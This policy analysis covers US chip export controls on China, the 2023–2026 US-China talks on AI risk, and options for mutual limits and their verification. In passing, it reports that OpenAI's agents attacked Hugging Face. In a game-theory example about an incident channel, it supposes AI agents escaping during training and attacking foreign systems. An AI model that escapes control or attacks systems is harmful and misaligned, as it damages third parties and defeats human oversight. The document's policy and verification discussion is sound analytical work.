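China's need for American chips will change as it makes more of its own. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of compute this year and Chinese factories supply 20. Suppose also that demand grows by 50% a year while factory output doubles every year.

| Year | Demand | Domestic supply | Unmet demand | Share unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
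| 1 | 150 | 40 | 110 | 73% |
| 2 | 225 | 80 | 145 | 64% |
| 3 | 338 | 160 | 178 | 53% |
| 4 | 506 | 320 | 186 | 37% |
| 5 | 759 | 640 | 119 | 16% |

The share of demand that Chinese factories can't meet falls from 80% to about 53% in three years, and supply overtakes demand during the sixth year. But the shortage more than doubles in the first three years, from 80 units to 178. Chinese companies would be complaining more than ever while their government could see domestic supply catching up. This may partly explain why companies want H200s and Beijing is willing to wait.

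#### When should Washington trade?

The same numbers can show when a bargain is possible. Suppose the share of unmet demand measures both the value to Beijing of relief from the controls and the advantage Washington would lose by granting it. Assume also that limits on China's AI would be a loss of 50 for Beijing and a gain of 60 for Washington.

At the start, relief from the chip controls is worth 80 to Beijing, which would gladly accept the limits in exchange. Washington refuses, because it would lose 80 by granting relief and gain 60 from the limits. In the third year relief is worth 53, so both sides would gain from a trade. In the fourth it is worth 37, and Beijing would no longer accept the limits. The two governments have about one year to agree, but the INF Treaty took eight years from NATO's decision.

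If Washington valued the limits at 85 instead of 60, it would offer the trade immediately, when Beijing had the most to gain. A government that cares a great deal about the shared danger should therefore bargain early. Waiting makes sense mainly for a government that would rather keep its lead. It can also make sense if Beijing is likely to become less reluctant to accept limits, for example because a serious accident makes its leaders more afraid of AI. Gorbachev's rise to power was a change of this kind, and NATO did not plan it.

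#### Newer chips

Supporters of the controls can reply that the example treats all compute as the same. American companies keep improving their chips, so China's factories may produce more and more chips without matching the ones its best laboratories want. Mathur (2026) points out in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that the H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Chinese buyers will pay more for newer chips. Sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, over three times the price of the H200 version.

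Suppose 40% of China's demand can be met only by chips as good as Nvidia's newest, which Chinese factories can't make. Domestic supply would cover the rest by the fourth year, but the unmet share would never fall below 40%. The controls would keep much of their value for as long as Nvidia stayed ahead. The assumption that Chinese output will double every year may also be too generous, given China's problems with lithography and memory. If output grew by only 50% a year, the unmet share would stay at 80%.

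Enforcement could also give Washington more to bargain with. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, The Straits Times reports. A Chinese laboratory that can rent a Blackwell chip in Malaysia has less reason to press its government for a deal. If the November rule closes that route, Washington could offer to reopen it.

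The reply is convincing about value, but it makes the first condition harder to meet. Washington is least willing to sell the newest chips, and the Trump administration turned down Nvidia's request to sell Blackwells in China. Washington has instead allowed sales of the H200, which Beijing mostly keeps out. Renting could partly solve this problem, because a data centre can end a customer's access but a seller cannot recall a chip. BIS can already license large rentals case by case, so Washington could let Chinese companies use Blackwells in foreign data centres as long as China kept to an agreement on AI safety.

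## What happened when Washington pursued controls and AI risk talks together?

From 2023 to 2026 the US and Chinese governments talked about AI risk while Washington tightened its chip controls, loosened them, and then tightened them again. Beijing repeatedly objected to the controls but never openly broke off talks on AI because of them. The two governments' agreements were general, and none included a limit that an outsider could check. The controls may have contributed to this, but the main reason was probably that neither government wanted binding limits.

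### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

BIS tightened its chip export rules on 17 October 2023. Two weeks later the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 governments and the European Union recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. On 15 November Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI risk. They also agreed to restore contacts between their armed forces, which Beijing had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

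Both leaders raised the controls. According to the Chinese account, Xi told Biden that the controls had seriously harmed China's legitimate interests. The White House said Biden had promised to keep others from using advanced American technology against US security. Neither leader made the AI talks depend on the controls.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, one of the American leads, also worked on the chip controls and had publicly explained their aim in 2022. A week before the talks, Washington had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. On the day of the meeting, Biden said he would double the tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50%. Afterwards, the White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its delegation had taken a stern position on American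 restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides published no joint statement and held no second round.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and reached the clearest agreement of the period. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Days earlier, Washington had reportedly ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced AI chips. BIS announced its December restrictions on chipmaking two weeks after the summit, and China responded with its ban on mineral exports.

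The Lima statement required little of either side, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. In September 2024, China had declined to endorse a non-binding document with similar language at a conference on military AI in Seoul, but Xi accepted such language in a statement with Biden alone.

### Two years without a meeting

The next formal AI meeting came 28 months after Geneva. The gap began while Biden was tightening the controls and continued after Trump let Nvidia sell China the H20 and then the H200. If the controls had been the main obstacle, the talks should have resumed sooner once Washington relaxed them. The trade war probably mattered more, since both governments spent much of 2025 on tariffs and rare earths. China's account of the October meeting between Trump and Xi in Busan only listed AI among several subjects on which the two countries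 could cooperate.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed a Board of Trade to manage tariffs on some goods but did little about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Trump avoided a confrontation over the AI race, both there and when Xi visited Washington in September, because he did not want to upset the truce. Their officials did not hold a formal meeting on AI until four months after the Beijing visit.

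Trump's chip policy was mixed that month. BIS had approved large H200 sales to China, but it also confirmed that its licence rules covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### The September 2026 agreement

Neither government favoured slowing AI down when the talks resumed. Trump had rejected calls from American companies to pace its development, arguing that China would catch up. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also dismissed those calls and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he wanted to avoid shared risks and keep the two countries' AI systems from splitting apart, and that he expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models.

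Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent said he wanted "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" to be more open with each other. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

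China's Commerce Ministry called the 2026 talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI outside those consultations, in Geneva, where officials from the National Security Council and the State Department met Chinese diplomats. In 2026 the Treasury secretary and a vice premier handled AI alongside tariffs and rare earths. This gave AI risk a regular place on the agenda but also made it easier to trade AI concessions for economic ones. Washington tried to prevent such trades by keeping chip controls out of the talks.

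After Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They also promised a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House said the two governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, but Chinese officials have continued to say AI in their statements.

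Neither government defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which serves developers around the world, including Chinese ones, though the agents were not aiming at China. Washington might treat a similar attack as a domestic crime, while Beijing might feel entitled to a warning. Unless the two governments decide beforehand what counts as an incident and what they will share, they will be arguing about the channel when they need to use it.

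The Trump administration also set limits on what the dialogue could become. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

The September agreement came during a lull in the controls. Commerce had added no companies to its blacklist for almost a year, the H200 was legally on sale, and the two leaders extended their trade truce by two months.

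### A new rule before the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" in Shenzhen and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned both countries against illusions about their differences.

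BIS released the rule on remote access less than a week later, three days before the summit and hours before Bessent left for Asia. The Los Angeles Times reported that the rule strengthened his position before the talks, but that was probably not the main reason for the timing. Bessent had been pressing for action for months, and Huang's resignation earlier in November had turned the diversion of chips into a public scandal and removed the industry's best-known opponent of the controls. The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* that Beijing had been preparing for tougher rules since the resignation.

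China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November with "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition". It said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed and threatened the supply of semiconductors. "If the US persists", it added, China would take countermeasures. The ministry named no countermeasure and set no deadline, which left Xi free to receive Trump the next day. It also did not say it might stop the AI talks.

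Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport, The Straits Times reported. In their meeting on 19 November, he said the two countries should manage any disagreements they could not resolve at once, to keep them from escalating. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought Chinese officials understood that a split in Trump's cabinet had produced the new rule, and so had a reason to protect their relationship with the president himself.

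American officials kept some difficult subjects out of the talks. An official had told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent would raise the Nvidia affair in his own meetings. But Bessent said afterwards that Huang had not come up in his conversations with the Chinese, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

### What did Trump and Xi agree about military AI?

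The American account came from Bessent, who said in a CNBC interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said their agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

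Bessent's first description covers every military decision an AI system makes, which would include a drone choosing a target. His second covers only the launch of a major operation, so a general could approve an offensive and leave thousands of later choices to machines. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. The difference matters because armed forces already use AI to identify objects in drone footage and assess threats, and the results strongly influence what a human later approves.

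The Chinese account was more general. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI "always" under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's published summary of the meeting did not mention limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side included the promise Bessent described in a written statement.

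Trump and Xi could have put their agreement on military AI in writing, but they did not. On the same day, they and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Either the two governments had not settled the wording on AI, or at least one of them did not want to be held to it. Neither has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

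The Lima statement is stronger on paper because both governments published it in nearly the same words, while only one government has described Bessent's version. Bessent's version covers far more military activity than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

#### "Nothing to do with competition"

Bessent was right that the promise doesn't limit how many chips either country has or how good its models are, but competition affects whether commanders will keep it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He thought commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless both sides defined which decisions humans must make. An army that expects to be slower than its enemy has the most reason to let the machine decide, so a larger American lead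 might make the promise harder for China to keep.

Bessent also gave safety as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyber attacks. That might be true of cyber attacks, since a defender with better AI can find software flaws first. But a country can't prevent accidents with a rival's military AI by having better AI itself.

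#### "Joint guardrails"

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The day after meeting Xi, he announced in Washington that the two leaders would "do some joint guardrails". He gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when they would take effect, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

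These statements conflict less than they seem to. Trump objects to international bodies with authority over American companies, and a deal with Xi alone would not create one. At the same press conference, he said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell none, though he thought China would then make its own. He did not offer chips in return for the guardrails. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the Global Times that Washington seemed to want both countries to manage the risks together while it kept its technological advantage.

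#### The promised dialogue

The two governments confirmed that they would hold their next AI dialogue on 27 November, again as part of the trade consultations, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). They had expected to settle the details of the incident channel at about that time. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead as planned or what it produced.

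Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any agreement on guardrails there would probably be between the two presidents. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January, which leaves officials little time to make their general promises specific before tariffs and minerals take up their attention again.

### China's position in its own words

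Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to contain China. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. The day after BIS tightened the chip rules that October, he presented a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing. The initiative opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to the chip controls.

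The same document calls for AI to remain under human control and for companies to test and assess its risks. Xi used almost the same words about human control in Shenzhen three years later. Chinese officials therefore treat safety and access to technology as one subject, while Washington has tried to keep them separate. In the Chinese view, a country that withholds chips is failing to cooperate on AI, whatever it says about risk.

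China has also objected to countries seeking an advantage in military AI. In 2021 it submitted a paper to a UN arms-control meeting that urged major countries to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, and not to seek absolute military advantage. The Lima statement repeated the call for prudent and responsible development but omitted the call not to seek absolute advantage, which is the part that conflicts with American policy.

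#### A world AI organisation

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and technical standards and help poorer countries gain access to AI. He complained that a shortage of chips was holding AI back and warned that the technology might be limited to a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the organisation at that year's APEC summit in South Korea.

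This proposal would serve Chinese interests by making China a leading supplier of AI to countries that feel excluded by Washington, and the American controls are one reason those countries might listen. It would also reduce some shared risks if members agreed on how to test models. But Beijing did not propose a limit on compute or on the training of frontier models, so the organisation would not be an arms-control body.

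The two governments also disagree about who should take part. China wants the United Nations and a new organisation to have a large role, while Trump prefers a private understanding with Xi. This disagreement has not prevented meetings, because China has accepted bilateral talks without giving up its larger proposal.

#### Does China want superintelligence?

China says it wants specialised AI that makes industry more productive and life better, not an all-powerful general system. The Los Angeles Times reports that, in China's account, the danger comes from American companies that pursue general AI with little government control. If China's claim about its aims were true, it would weaken the argument that the United States has to race, because no rival would be about to reach superintelligence first.

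There is some evidence that general intelligence is not China's main goal in AI. The government's "AI Plus" programme focuses on using AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and Chinese laboratory leaders told Graylin in 2026 that general intelligence was one long-term goal among several. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI. The term can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI such as chatbots, so the Politburo may not have meant superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has been much clearer that general intelligence is his company's goal.

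A government short of chips also has a reason to play down a race it might lose. The claim would be easier to believe if Beijing offered to let others check it, for example by reporting its largest training runs.

### Why were the agreements so general?

If the controls had made the difference, the agreements should have become more specific when Washington relaxed them and vaguer when it tightened them.

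| Meeting | Chip policy at the time | Most specific result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2023 | Tightening | A promise to hold talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tightening | None published |
| Lima, November 2024 | Tightening | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Mixed | Nothing that led to an AI meeting before September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Relaxed | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |
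| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightening | Human involvement in major military operations, according to Bessent |

The pattern is weak. The clearest promise came while Biden was tightening the controls, but the only new institutions were set up under Trump, who was relaxing them. Six meetings under two presidents are too few to show how the controls affected the talks. The main controls were also in force during all six, so nobody knows what Beijing would have agreed to without them.

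Beijing's behaviour over Taiwan is more useful evidence. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to the island. Yet it attended the Geneva meeting a week after the Huawei decision and held the Shenzhen summit three days after the remote access rule. Chinese leaders probably either mind the controls less than arms for Taiwan or value the AI talks more than the nuclear ones. They may still have let the Geneva talks lapse partly out of anger at the controls, without saying so.

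#### How the controls could weaken an incident channel

Even if the controls did not prevent the agreements, they could make the incident channel less useful. Suppose that a Chinese company's AI agents escape during training and attack systems in other countries. If Beijing says nothing, there is a 2% chance that Washington will take it for a deliberate attack and respond in a way that does China 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is therefore 20 units. If reporting the incident would do 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, Beijing should report it.

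Now suppose the company was using smuggled chips, and a report would help American investigators find the smugglers. If that raises Beijing's loss from reporting to 30, Beijing does better by staying silent. The two governments could reduce the problem by promising not to use reports to enforce export controls, although Washington would be reluctant to give up the information.

#### Trust

Neither government trusts the other much, which helps explain why they have chosen promises that need no inspections. Distrust can also make a communication channel useless in a crisis. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

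The United States and China have not defined an AI incident. AI incidents are harder to describe than nuclear ones because they range from a chatbot's error to an attack by hundreds of agents, and the two governments have only just begun trying. Distrust does not explain the lack of a definition. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other too, but they could describe the event they feared. They set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

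#### Little appetite for limits

Both governments have also avoided binding limits on frontier AI outside their talks with each other. The United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the accord that Trump signed with American companies in September 2026 is voluntary. China regulates its own companies' AI more strictly, but its rules do not impose duties based on what a model can do. In 2024 each country supported the other's non-binding resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly.

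This explains the record better than the controls or distrust alone. It explains why the agreements were general whether controls were tight or relaxed, and why two governments that disagree about chips dismissed the same calls to slow down within days of each other.

The controls may still have affected what each government wanted. A country that is behind has little reason to accept limits that would preserve its rival's lead, while a country that is ahead fears limits that would let its rival catch up. By widening the gap in compute, the controls could strengthen both objections, even while officials keep meeting.

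## Which mutual limits could work while the US keeps denying chips?

Washington and Beijing could probably agree on incident reports, a narrow promise about military decisions and some shared safety tests while the chip controls stay in force. These need little inspection and barely change the gap between the two countries. A cap on training runs is harder. Denying China chips would give Washington more time to react to a violation, but it also pushes China to make its own, which inspectors would struggle to count. A fixed ratio of total compute could preserve the American lead by agreement, but Beijing would want a lot in return.

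### When a rival's gain blocks a deal

Governments sometimes turn down agreements that would help them. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, argued in 1988 that a state may do this if its partner would gain more, because the partner might later use the difference against it. He expressed the idea as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

Here *U* is how much the state values the deal, *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much it minds a gap in the partner's favour. Suppose a limit on AI gives Washington a gain of 3 and Beijing a gain of 5. If Washington's *k* is 1, *U* is 3 − 2 = 1 and Washington accepts. If *k* is 2, *U* is −1 and Washington refuses, even though the limit would have made it safer. But if Beijing added a concession that moved one unit of gain to Washington, each side would gain 4 and *k* would no longer matter.

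In 1991 Robert Powell asked why states mind a rival's gain. His answer was that they fear the rival will turn it into military force. When war would cost too much to be worth fighting, the same states can cooperate. On this view, *k* is very high for anyone who thinks a lead in AI could decide a war. Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

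Duncan Snidal showed that the fear of falling behind a partner is strongest between two states and fades quickly as more take part, since a state that loses ground to one may gain on others. AI is close to the two-state case, because the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else. A measure against terrorists is an exception, since it would help both countries without changing the gap between them.

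Denying China chips makes this problem easier for Washington and harder for Beijing. A government with several times its rival's compute can tolerate small gains by the rival, but the government with less will distrust any limit that might keep it behind.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) argues that even a fair deal can fail if nobody can safely check it. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but what they see may also help their own government attack that country. A deal is possible only if each side can safely allow as much openness as the other needs.

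Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, which gave him a reason to obstruct the inspections whether or not he was hiding weapons.

The SALT negotiators could rely partly on satellites for verification, because each side could count the other's missile silos from orbit without entering a base. Satellites can't show what a chip is computing. An inspector inside a data centre could find out more, but might also learn how a company trains its models or which building would be the best target for sabotage.

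### The naval ratio of 1922

A mutual limit can be unequal. In November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), 15 of them still under construction. The treaty that followed allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. The United States gave up a building programme that might have produced the world's largest fleet and in return got a fixed margin over Japan.

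Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage because its planners thought it needed that much to defend itself. It accepted 60% partly because the navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, knew that Japan could not outbuild the United States. The United States and Britain also promised not to fortify many of their Pacific islands further, so their larger fleets would have had trouble fighting near Japan. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so US negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60% if pressed.

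The Washington treaty needed no inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. But competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size and not in number. When the London treaty of 1930 extended limits to those ships, many Japanese officers saw it as a humiliation, and a nationalist shot the prime minister. The armed forces gained influence after they seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan then demanded naval equality, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and was free of its limits at the end of 1936.

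A weaker country may accept a limit that preserves its rival's lead if the limit saves it money and the stronger country also gives up some ability to threaten it. Japan accepted a lower limit on large warships than the US on those terms in 1922, and the arrangement lasted as long as Japan's leaders could defend it at home. An agreement on compute would need an equivalent of the US promise not to build new fortifications on certain Pacific islands, perhaps a limit on using AI to track China's nuclear forces.

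### Five possible limits

#### Incident notification

Each government would tell the other when an AI system did something dangerous that could look like an attack, as the channel announced in September 2026 is meant to allow. This would require no advance inspections. However, it would be hard to know whether a government had stayed silent about an incident. If the incident harmed computers abroad, the victims may find out, but an accident inside a laboratory could remain secret.

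Outside evaluators might help. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei has proposed placing them permanently in each frontier company, where they would have the same access as employees and report incidents as part of their job. Beijing would have to accept a similar arrangement for Chinese laboratories, perhaps with Chinese evaluators.

Mutual reporting would require both sides to give up some secrecy but no compute. Chip denial weakens this arrangement a little, because a Chinese report could expose smuggled chips.

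#### Human control of major military decisions

To check this promise, inspectors would need to know whether an officer had made a decision or only approved what a program chose, and no instrument can measure that. An army could also change its software as soon as the inspectors left.

The promise will therefore last only if each side would want to keep it anyway. That is probably true of keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, but it may not be true of keeping them in charge of ordinary military operations, where the faster side has an advantage. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Defense Department strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that relies on AI to process information and speed up commanders' decisions. The strategy also aims to integrate nuclear command and communications.

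Both countries would give up some speed. Denying chips has little direct effect, although it may tempt Chinese commanders to break the promise if they fear being slower.

#### Shared tests and red lines

The two countries could agree to test models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons, and to require precautions once a model crossed an agreed threshold. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese academics already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. The Chinese company Zhipu joined the corporate safety pledges at the Seoul summit in 2024, although China did not join the governments' statement there, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025).

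Inspectors would need to know that a laboratory had tested the model it was actually using, at full strength. Sharing the test questions is risky because a developer could train its model on them, and questions about weapons may teach the people who read them. Each government could instead test the other's models with its own secret questions, on a sealed computer that reveals only the score.

If developers had to stop improving any model that crossed a red line, the American lead would disappear, because American laboratories would reach the line first and wait while Chinese ones caught up. Washington would prefer a red line that only triggers safeguards, such as better protection against theft, since American laboratories could meet those and continue.

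Denying chips could help the US and China set mutual limits by delaying Chinese laboratories. If those laboratories reach a dangerous ability six months after American ones, the two governments have six months to agree on tests and precautions for it. They would have to use that time, though, and distrust over chips may lead them to refuse foreign testers.

#### Caps on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The coalition would have to approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24, and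 smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100s, or chips with equivalent computing power, outside a monitored building. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the banned number of operations. A cluster of 750 H100s, about the most a Chinese company can rent without triggering the November rule, would need 16 days.

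Better algorithms would weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in three years 16 H100s could do in 27 days what would now take them two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which would intrude on people's work far more than counting chips does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before.

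The United States would lose its technological lead under a cap this low, as Scher and colleagues admit. Their draft includes export controls, but mainly on countries that refuse to join. If China signed, Washington would have little reason left to deny it chips.

A higher cap might bind only the United States. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and an American company builds a system able to do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues, and the two governments agree to let China check that American companies are moving slowly. Because US denial has left China with so few chips, the agreement mainly restricts the United States, and most of the monitoring takes place there. China may receive older American models in return.

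##### How denial buys time

Denying China chips would make a cap easier for Washington to accept, because the US would have longer to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their compute keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to learn, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

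The longer the pause lasted, the faster the follower could catch up, because its stock of chips would be growing. If catching up would take 12 months at the start, it would take 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's example, once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than a country gains by cooperating. The pause reaches that point after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to about 32 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

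The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. Slowing the growth of China's compute, by denial or by agreement, should extend the limit. But Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the model includes only the resources spent on monitoring, not the security risk that Coe and Vaynman described, which Beijing would probably care about most.

#### Ratios of total compute

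A treaty could fix each country's total compute, as the 1922 naval treaty fixed tonnage for the largest warships. Suppose both countries froze their compute at 7 to 1, roughly the ratio of new chips they have received since 2022. Better algorithms would still triple their effective compute every year, so China would be about 21 months behind (ln 7 ÷ ln 3 = 1.77 years). If compute also grew fivefold a year, China would be less than nine months behind at the same ratio. Even the naval treaty's ratio of 5 to 3 would leave China five or six months behind during a freeze, close to the gap between the best US and Chinese models in 2026.

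Someone in Washington who measures the lead in months should therefore find a freeze attractive. But a 5 to 3 ratio would still be a large concession, because the two countries' systems would be much closer in capability than at 7 to 1.

A compute ratio generous to China would require the United States to relax its chip controls. If the United States kept all its compute, China would need to quadruple its own to reach 5 to 3, which it could not do soon without foreign chips. A ratio of 7 to 1 would not require relaxing the controls, but it is far harsher than the 5 to 3 ratio that Japan eventually rejected, and Beijing expects to do better than 7 to 1 with chips from its own factories.

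| Limit | What must be verified? | Does chip denial help or hurt? | What the US gives up | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Whether a government is hiding an incident | Hurts a little, because reports may expose smuggling | Secrecy about accidents | Secrecy about accidents |
| Human control of major military decisions | Whether a person really decides | Little direct effect, but may tempt China to automate | Some speed | Some speed |
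| Shared tests and red lines | Whether laboratories test their real models and take precautions | Helps by giving time, hurts by reducing access | Some test methods, and its lead if the line means stopping | Control over who sees its models before release |
| Caps on training runs | Where chips are and what they compute | Helps by slowing a cheat, hurts by encouraging Chinese-made chips | Most of its lead under an equal cap | The chance to overtake, and the secrecy of its data centres |
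| Ratios of total compute | How many chips each side has | Helps Washington get a favourable ratio, makes Beijing less willing | Growth in its own compute | Equality |

### How would inspectors check chips and data centres?

A cap or ratio needs answers to two questions. Are the owners of known data centres telling the truth about what their chips are doing? Does anyone have chips that nobody has declared? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways of finding out, which they call layers:

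- Security features inside a chip could record what it runs.
- Taps on the cables between chips could show whether the data passing through matches the declared work.
- Sensors could measure electricity use, to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips are doing.
- Employees could report violations through whistleblower programmes.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Each country's intelligence agencies could look for violations themselves.

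An inspector could also repeat part of a declared training run on a separate computer that both governments had examined, and compare the results. If the company had secretly trained a different model, the results should not match. This is the most promising answer to Coe and Vaynman because the computer could show inspectors only whether the results matched, so the company could prove compliance without revealing its model or data.

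Most of this equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that people could bypass the chip features and external devices until engineers make substantial progress. The three methods that rely on people could start sooner, but whistleblowers would have to defy their own government if it ordered the violation, which would be very dangerous in China.

Hidden chips are a harder problem than chips in known data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they pay more attention to monitoring known data centres than to finding unknown ones. Epoch AI's catalogue, which covers only large data centres, locates about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Its separate count of owners traces 15.7 million chips to companies. Governments could find more than a research institute can, but satellites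 reliably spot only sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Once a smaller site is enough to break an agreement, Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls also depend on separate checks, such as checks on how buyers use their chips and whether restricted customers are renting equivalent compute. Money spent on verification for a treaty would therefore not be wasted if the treaty failed.

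#### Why Chinese-made chips make it harder

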